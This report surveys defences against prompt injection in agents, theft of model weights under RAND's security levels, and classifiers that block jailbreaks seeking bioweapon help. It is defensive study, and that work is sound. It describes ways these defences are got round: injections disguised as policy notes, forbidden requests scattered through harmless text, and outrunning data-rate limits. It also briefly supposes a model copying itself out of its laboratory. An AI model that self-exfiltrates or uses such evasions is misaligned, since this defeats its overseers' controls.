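Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The human attackers collectively succeeded on all of a selected set of scenarios, while one of the automatic attacks succeeded on 69%. Some successful injections looked like routine office notes, for example by presenting the harmful action as a step required by company policy. A filter strict enough to catch those would also block many genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

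These percentages don't predict how often attacks on a hospital would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power, and sometimes the filter's confidence scores, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. That effort matters to a deployer whose likely attackers are opportunists, but once somebody has found a working attack, others can easily copy it.

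### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Five of the fourteen people who wrote that paper had also worked on CaMeL, a defence from Google and ETH Zurich that was not among the twelve. CaMeL keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do, instead of trying to make a model better at recognising injected instructions.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a division of labour in which a "privileged" model plans and a "quarantined" model reads. Suppose the secretary asks the agent to find the delivery date in the pharmacy's latest email and put it in the ward calendar.

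1. The privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short computer program that fetches the email, extracts a date and creates a calendar entry. The plan is now fixed.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it reaches the email, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no access to tools and can only hand back a date.
3. The software labels each value with its origin. The date came from the pharmacy's email, and the name of the calendar came from the secretary.
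4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules that the hospital has set. A date from an outside email may go into a calendar.

If the email contains hidden instructions to forward patient records, they may alter the quarantined model's output. But the model cannot forward anything, and the program has no step that does, so the attacker can at most cause a wrong date.

The labels matter more when the plan includes a risky action. If the secretary asks the agent to send a patient's appointment letter to the address in the latest email, the program has to send a letter. The labels show that the address came from an outsider, and the hospital's rules can make the software stop and ask the secretary, or compare the address with the patient's file.

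Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks such as paying bills and booking travel, with attacks planted in the material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure there than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or restricting which tools an agent can use, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. A good AgentDojo score is weak evidence on its own, since Spotlighting also did well against the benchmark's fixed attacks. CaMeL's structure is better evidence, because an attacker's text never reaches the planner, so making it more persuasive doesn't help.

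It is hard to measure precisely how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, while under attack on AgentDojo, completed 61% of tasks with no defence, 66% with Spotlighting and only 32% with a filter that looked for injections. But the benchmark is flawed because in some tasks the planted attack replaces information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill, so the agent could not complete them with any defence.

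CaMeL suits tasks that can be planned in advance, such as the calendar request. It does not suit "deal with whatever the estates department is asking for", because the privileged model would have to read the email to know what to plan. Browsing often has the same problem, since the next click depends on what the page shows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that this drawback will shrink as models get better at planning, but a better planner would still lack the information it isn't allowed to see.

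When one agent in a multi-agent system copies an attacker's text from a web page into its request to another agent, the other agent may treat that text as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to such systems, so that outside text stays untrusted as it passes between agents.

### A low success rate or a limited loss

David C advises organisations to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary software, rather than another language model, to limit what they can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from the public, for example, should have no more access to patient records than the public has. He also recommends logging the agent's actions, because failed actions may show that an attacker is practising,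 and is wary of any product said to "stop" prompt injection. He adds that a language model may be unsuitable if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The hospital could accept the agent only if a red team that knows the safeguards and has 100 tries per scenario hijacks it in fewer than 5% of scenarios. Or it could accept the agent only if no outside text can make it send patient data out of the hospital, even if the model follows every instruction in that text.

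A success rate can be measured for any agent without restricting the agent. But the result depends on the attacker, as the figures for Fable 5.1 show, and a new collection of attacks can invalidate it within weeks. A wrong calendar entry also counts the same as a stolen set of records, unless the hospital tallies them separately or puts a price on each.

The limit on losses is easier to test in one respect, because the red team doesn't have to find clever wording. It can take the model's place, order whatever actions it likes, and see whether the software blocks them. A single leak disproves the claimed limit, but a better injection technique doesn't weaken it. However, the software has to be sound. In the ChatGPT Agent test, a hijacked agent led to a stolen session because of flaws in the surrounding software. The hospital also has to think of the harmful actions beforehand. The restriction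 also makes the agent less useful, because an agent that cannot combine outside email with patient records cannot answer a patient who writes to ask when their appointment is.

The limit is the better criterion for losses the hospital could not accept even once, such as the release of its patients' records, because no measured attack success rate stays low against every attacker. A success rate is adequate for mistakes that staff can notice and undo. Consumer browser agents are harder to judge by either standard. Their owners want them to shop, write and book while logged in everywhere, so developers can forbid much less, and the decision rests mainly on a success rate. Auto mode does block dangerous actions, but it relies on a classifier to identify them, and attackers can fool classifiers too.

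## Protecting model weights from theft

The safeguards around a browser agent, including any classifier that vets its actions, run on the developer's computers. Someone who steals the model's weights can run the model elsewhere without them.

Much of the later work on preventing weight theft builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its network) to use them. The report put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

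A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model, but it can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models and were using them outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights. If someone had, Anthropic could not have stopped them from making more copies, training the model further so that it no longer refused requests, or publishing the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

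Legal takedown requests offer a partial remedy for theft. NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly available weights, points out that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects whether these requests work. A state with its own data centres could ignore such requests.

A thief can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, so delaying the release doesn't protect them. A company therefore has to decide whether its security is good enough before it trains a model, not only before it releases one.

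### Five attackers and five levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers into five classes by how much they can spend on one operation. For each class, they define a security level that should stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, a log of who uses sensitive files |
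| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, reviews by outside security experts |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, a programme against insider threats |
| States' standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications | SL4 | A hardware limit on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
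| Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. SL5 is defined more tentatively than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones.

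The report lists 38 routes to the weights and estimates, from interviews with 32 experts, how likely each class of attacker is to succeed with each route against an ordinary technology company. An attempt succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them. A crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance of succeeding with bribery. A state has a 20–40% chance of succeeding with an armed break-in in a standard operation and a 60–80% chance in a top-priority one, and the same chances of getting into a network with no outside connections. The figures are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which differed most on state attackers.

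Strong protection against one route of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone steals a forgotten copy from a less secure server. The scheme also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret, so a company whose own government is willing to use force against it faces a much harder problem.

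### What Anthropic promises, and whom it leaves out

Anthropic's safety policy refers to RAND's levels, so it can be placed roughly on this scale. Its current security standard, ASL-3, requires weights to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" (Anthropic, 2025) but does not require protection against states. In May 2025 the company also narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled senior researcher, so ASL-3 appeared to require less protection against insiders than SL3.

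The measures Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in 2024 resemble RAND's. Employees would get only temporary access to weights, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them.

Anthropic changed what it promises to do next in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that SL4, previously a commitment for more capable models, is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep ASL-3 whatever its competitors do, but will adopt stronger security only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the industry protect against all insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic's *Frontier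 Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds non-binding goals, including ambitious security research projects, two of which had begun by April.

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted frameworks of this kind. The EU, in its code of practice, asks developers to state which attackers their security should stop. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues found that the leading developers had not yet fully carried out even basic steps such as gathering all copies of the weights in a few monitored places and reducing the number of people with access.

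### Work on the highest level

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. The security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic contributed, but they do not necessarily endorse the result. The group has published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

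The draft puts the laboratory's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" on that network. Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Researchers who don't need the weights work outside the enclaves. The draft bans phones and other wireless devices wherever staff handle protected information, and nobody may be there alone. Data travelling between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

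The draft concentrates on items that take years to obtain, especially buildings and chips. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial suppliers generally leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. They count a model that tries to copy itself out of the laboratory as an insider threat, but leave measures designed for it to a later version.

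In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) reported that one kind of SL5 facility can be built today with proven technology. It runs finished models, passes data through one-way links, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. Because the facility has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and trials. This finding is compatible with the Task Force's later date, because a laboratory that trains models has to change its software constantly.

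RAND's newer guide for organisations, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, arranges measures by stage, from design to operation, and ranks them by how much risk they are likely to remove. That helps a company decide what to do first. It is less useful for setting an acceptance criterion, because a company that has worked through the list still will not know from the ranking which attackers it can stop.

### A limit on outgoing data

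A leading model is a very large file, but the text it produces is small, so a device that limits how fast data can leave the building slows a thief much more than it slows ordinary use. The shortest copying time is the size of the model divided by the permitted rate. The table shows this time for a 1-terabyte model and the number of conversations the same connection could carry if each user received ten words a second at six bytes a word.

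| Limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Simultaneous conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | About 167,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | About 17,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | About 1,700 |

The strictest limit would suit a research team but not a popular chatbot. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about the measure. Some called it incredibly useful, while others called it both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by summarising results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answer out. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output people need.

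The limit also has to be in hardware, because an intruder who controls the computers could change a limit set in software. It has to apply to the combined output of all copies of the model. If a company keeps the model in 100 enclaves, each limited to 100 kilobytes a second, an attacker inside all of them could take a different hundredth from each and have the whole model in 28 hours. A thief may also be able to make do with a smaller file. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to four, a common way to make models cheaper to run, would cut the time to copy the model from one enclave from 116 days to 29, though this would reduce its quality somewhat.

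Even a 116-day delay helps only if, in that time, someone notices the theft or the model loses its value. Nevo and colleagues report that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A thief who used a tenth of the permitted rate to avoid disturbing normal traffic would need more than three years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

Attackers could bypass the limit in several ways. An employee could carry out a disk, and the draft SL5 standard provides an opportunity by requiring encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves. An attacker could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which are permitted output. Nevo and colleagues estimated that a top-priority state operation would have a 40–60% chance of success with that method. A spy could also steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that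 a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

### What could show that a level has been reached

Implementing every measure on RAND's list for SL4 does not prove that a company's model weights are secure. Nevo and colleagues describe their lists as estimated minimum requirements, not a standard, and their experts could not agree on what the top levels need. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Herley's argument implies that nothing could prove a list sufficient, although a successful theft could show that it was not.

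An outside audit can at least establish whether the measures exist and work as described. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends audits and attack tests by external experts. But auditors need standards to audit against, and those for AI data centres are unfinished. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is still identifying threats and gaps, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) looks for gaps in how existing standards address attackers that include states and sophisticated insiders. An auditor is also unlikely to find a flaw that a state's engineers have hidden in a chip. People without an auditor's access know even less. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic largely judges its own progress and decides what to withhold from its public reports, though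 it has a legitimate reason to withhold some information, since a detailed account of its defences would help attackers.

Red-teaming tests whether the measures stop a real attempt, but a company can't hire a red team with a state's capabilities. Ten skilled people with $1 million can imitate a crime syndicate, but nobody will fund 1,000 people for several years to test one laboratory. A lawful red team also cannot blackmail an engineer's family or tap a country's telephone network. Even if ten separate red-team operations all failed, the chance that a similar one would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

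The absence of any known theft is the weakest evidence that model weights are secure. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that has stolen a model has good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for US legislation would class the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, but a company can report only the thefts it notices. Fake weights that trigger an alarm when accessed help a little, because an alarm proves that there is an intruder. If no alarm goes off, there may be no intruder, or the intruder may have recognised the fake weights.

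Narrower claims are easier to test. For example, an engineer with full control of an enclave's computers can try to send out more data than the limit allows, much as a red team can act as a hijacked browser agent. RAND's SL4 includes regular attempts to remove the weights, both automated and manual. Passing such a test shows that no attacker, however skilled, can steal the weights over the tested connection, but it does not show that the system has reached SL4.

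### How high to aim

One reason to aim for strong security is that stealing a model can cost a state far less than training one. A standard state operation costs up to $10 million in RAND's scheme, while training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million. The leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year, and because they already have the staff and tools, adding one more target costs even less. A billion-dollar operation makes sense only if the model is worth more than that to the thief. The SL5 Task Force expects such models soon. Its main example is a model from a laboratory close to automating AI research, which could help a rival state build better models.

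Attackers may also become more capable without spending more. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach SL5, partly because AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. If so, measures that stop a crime syndicate today may not stop one next year, and a company would have to keep improving its security just to stay at SL3.

Strict security mainly burdens research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people are allowed to access them, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. The draft SL5 standard might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the sites could exchange large amounts of data only by moving disks. Anthropic argues that a company that accepted such burdens alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability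 to do safety research. It also argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive measures.

This argument is strongest for measures that slow researchers down every day. It is weaker for buildings and chips suitable for SL5. A company must order these years ahead, but they need not change how people work until it raises its security level. They cost money, but without them the company cannot move to SL5 when it needs to. Even with them, the Task Force's plan would require the company to recognise the need six months in advance.

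Stealing a model's weights does less harm when a comparable open-weight model exists, because the thief could simply download that one. RAND advises companies to consider whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. If an equally capable open-weight model were due in four months, a thief limited to 100 kilobytes a second would finish copying the closed model only days before the open one appeared, so SL5 would add little protection against misuse.

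The comparison has to be with the best model on the company's computers, though, which may be unreleased. Unlike an open-weight substitute, stolen weights also let an attacker inspect the exact model that the company's customers rely on, and practise evasion or prompt injection against it without being watched.

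## Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons

Anyone can open an account and ask a model for help, whereas stealing its weights takes money and skill. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users look for jailbreaks to get past these refusals. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in an area. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that universal jailbreaks were public and widely known for most models at the time.

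In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new safeguards meant to keep people from using jailbreaks to get help with biological weapons. The company published its criterion, much of its evidence and an outline of its threat model.

### A precaution, not a finding

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". The policy required stronger measures for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These measures, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), cover both what users can get out of the model and the security of its weights.

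Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some test tasks related to these weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The closer a model comes to the threshold, the longer it takes to tell whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards and kept the option of switching them off if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

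### Which attackers and which kinds of help

The attacker in Anthropic's threat model is a person or group with roughly an undergraduate degree in a technical subject. Making a biological weapon is a long process that often fails, and the experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would help mainly by giving advice throughout. Anthropic therefore assumed this attacker would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It focused on universal jailbreaks that are publicly known and leave the model nearly as capable as before.

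The safeguards do not aim to hide individual facts that anyone can look up. At first the new classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the policy also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A separate threshold covered help for state weapons programmes. Anthropic also considered attackers who find or buy a secret jailbreak, misuse the account of a customer exempt from the safeguards, or steal the model's weights, and judged that attackers were unlikely to succeed by any of these routes.

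The assurance is weakest when the model helps only briefly. Someone might get a good plan from the model in one sitting and then follow it for months without any AI. Anthropic left this case out of its main analysis but admitted that it had no confident view of how likely the case was.

### A criterion without a number

The policy required safeguards that made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic acknowledged that this had several reasonable readings and settled on two requirements. It had to identify the most likely ways AI could help somebody make and use a biological weapon, and put significant obstacles in the way of those uses. It counted only harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. Without a fixed year, each new model could pass by enabling only slightly more harm than the one before.

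Compared with the hospital's criterion for its phishing filter, Anthropic's describes the attacker well but has no threshold, confidence level or published limit on wrongly refused requests. Anthropic's reason is that nobody has solid real-world statistics on how often AI would lead to a biological attack, so any figure for the risk would be a guess.

It did make one testable prediction, that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. How reassuring this is depends on the assumption that attackers need sustained help. An attacker who could get everything useful in a single day would only have to wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. If each day had an independent 10% chance, a jailbreak would turn up within a month 96% of the time.

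### Classifiers trained from written rules

The main new safeguard is a pair of classifiers, separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains them.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In an example about chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
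2. A language model without safety training writes large numbers of questions and answers in each category.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples, or disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Engineers train the classifiers on the results, together with a stock of harmless questions so that they learn not to block too much.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt. After every token of the answer, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops as soon as the score passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues found that training worked better when it used the highest score so far instead of the latest one. Using the highest score matches how the classifier works in practice, where a single high score ends the answer.

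When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules, generate new training data and retrain the classifiers.

### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic first tested a prototype on invited red-teamers, who could win up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

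Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with an improved version of the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computation needed by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

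In February 2025 Anthropic opened the system to the public for a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four of the 339 participants, about 1%, did so in the last two days, one with a clearly universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. The low success rate is only limited reassurance, because anyone can use a universal jailbreak once one person publishes it.

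The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the answer out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally fix a weakness after learning of it.

The ASL-3 plan depends on repairing the safeguards quickly. Anthropic pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, scans conversations afterwards with slower but better classifiers, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. In one experiment, it split a collection of attacks in half, generated variations on the first half, and retrained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining and evaluation took a few hours, though deploying a new classifier can take days.

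The retrained classifier also blocked more legitimate material. On a set of difficult biology questions, its false-positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most of Claude's users never ask about advanced biology, so an average over all users doesn't show that those who do may be refused often. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers for this reason.

### From the tested system to the released one

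The classifiers released with Opus 4 were smaller than the ones that had withstood these red-teamers and were tuned to refuse less. Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. It tested a near-final version on 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, and the classifiers blocked 99.7%. On successful attacks collected from earlier red-teamers, the near-final version scored 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had resisted thousands of hours of attack.

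These results are good, but they cover only fixed attacks. Anthropic also had people attack the near-final system. They found several jailbreaks that worked to some degree, and Anthropic says it had an effective remedy for each.

It also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. Twenty-four people with technical training but none in biology spent up to 16 hours each planning how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Specialists graded the plans. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

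The comparison suggests that this jailbreak badly damaged the model's answers. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions against applying the result to other jailbreaks. The damage varies from one jailbreak to another. In a later test, one jailbreak cut Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, while another cut it to 49%.

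### The 2026 successor

That test comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who tried to fix two weaknesses in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had learned to scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, and to have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question.

The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run. Anthropic then had a classifier that needed less compute screen all conversations and pass only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to signals that Claude already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

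Red-teamers attacked each version with eight questions. In the table, a serious bypass is one that drew answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of the questions.

| System | Serious bypasses | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
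| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computation. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and if the older design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run Claude, the new one adds less than 1%. The refusal rate improved less than the published figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but when they ran the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073%.

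The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious bypass and no universal jailbreak. If the system were as vulnerable as the older design, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time, even if the queries were independent. Red-teamers paid through the bounty programme had also found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

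### A safety case with numbers

These results don't measure how much harm the remaining jailbreaks would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer might estimate it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The paper's safety case has four steps and concerns a hypothetical developer and an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

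1. **Measure the effort of a bypass.** Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers record how long they need to get each one answered. During this test the developer does not ban their accounts. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time.
2. **Estimate how many attackers would persist.** Experts judge how many people try each year and how long each would keep going.
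3. **Combine this with the capability gain.** The developer estimates an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of work with no AI, with an unguarded model and with the guarded one.
4. **Compare the extra harm with a tolerance.** The developer sets the tolerance beforehand and does not release the model if the estimate exceeds it.

Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage if one succeeds, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time *t* that attackers are willing to spend. The extra harm expected each year is

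*a* × *D* × ∫ [*p*_guarded(*t*) − *p*_none(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

where each *p* is the chance of success after time *t*, with the guarded model or with no AI. The red-team results enter through a second equation. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day and needs *E*(*r*) days in total to get *r* of them past the safeguards, then

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

In other words, safeguards leave the attacker's path unchanged but make it take longer.

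Suppose, using invented figures, that a project needs 200 requests to a model. At five requests a day, it takes 40 days with an unguarded model and then has a 2% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days, an attacker using a guarded model has the same 2% chance after 100 days. Of the ten people who try each year, five would work for 40 days, but only one would work for 100. The expected number of successes is then 0.1 a year with the unguarded model and 0.02 with the guarded one. If it would be 0.01 with no AI, the guarded model adds 0.01 a year, which is within a tolerance of 0.02.

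The risk calculation has to continue after release, because far more people can then look for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer keeps its red team working, lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, and promises to reduce the risk within a month if it is on course to exceed the tolerance. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the tolerance after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to use it. The method does not suit threats where an attacker needs only a few answers from the model, because the harm could come before the developer reacted.

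### The weakest estimates

The effort needed to bypass the safeguards is the only estimate that comes mainly from measurement, and even that requires extrapolating from paid red-teamers to attackers who might continue for months. Experts have to judge the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' persistence, although such events have hardly ever happened. In the invented example, if the share of attackers willing to work for 100 days is three in ten rather than one in ten, the extra successes rise from 0.01 to 0.05 a year and the model fails. Red-teaming could not establish which share is right.

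Some simplifications may also hide risk. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak does not change how many people try, although an easy method might attract people who would not have tried otherwise. It also assumes that attackers gain nothing from asking more questions than planned.

Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is generally more helpful than no model. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The model seems most useful for showing which estimate a decision depends on. For instance, Anthropic assumes that attackers need sustained help, which plays much the same role in its reasoning as persistence does in the model. But without the arithmetic, a reader can't see how much Anthropic's reasoning depends on that assumption.

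### Looking for a common standard

The safety case follows the five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, and Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 matches most of them. The company described its safeguards, gathered evidence, some of it from outsiders, planned to reassess at least once a year, and explained why it thought the result was sufficient. The decision was weakest on the first step, stating what the safeguards must achieve, because an evaluator cannot tell from "significant obstacles" how large an obstacle has to be.

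Two companies could both follow the procedure the principles prescribe and reach results that nobody can compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare, or how to strengthen them as models improve. It makes seven recommendations under four headings.

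- **Comparison between companies (two recommendations).** Developers should report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk and with false-positive rates. They should also report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
- **The deployment (one).** They should judge whether safeguards are adequate for each major way of offering a model, not once per model.
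- **Change over time (two).** They should specify how the requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, and report how they reassess safeguards after new findings.
- **Legitimate science (two).** They should give vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight wherever they relax restrictions.

The recommendation about deployments addresses a gap, because a single verdict on "Claude" would miss the differences between its deployments. The same Claude model may answer the public through classifiers, an exempt laboratory without them, and other customers through a partner's cloud service. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it had documented how its safeguards work on partners' platforms, but it kept the details internal. According to The Next Web, the company also ran 133 million contractor chats with the biological-weapons filters off.

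Developers can train against a shared benchmark's fixed list of attacks until the score means little. The requirement to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards would partly correct for this. GovAI considers its list incomplete because current evaluations mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine all the layers and indicate which attackers a deployment can resist, much as RAND's levels do for theft of model weights.

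### Who decides what is enough

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and to maintain red-teaming, bounties and controls on exempt customers. This prevents backsliding but ties the standard to an earlier product rather than to the risk. If a new model helps attackers twice as much, equally robust classifiers leave more danger than before, which is why GovAI wants requirements to rise with capability. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons, the policy recommends a higher standard to the whole industry, but Anthropic itself commits only to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.

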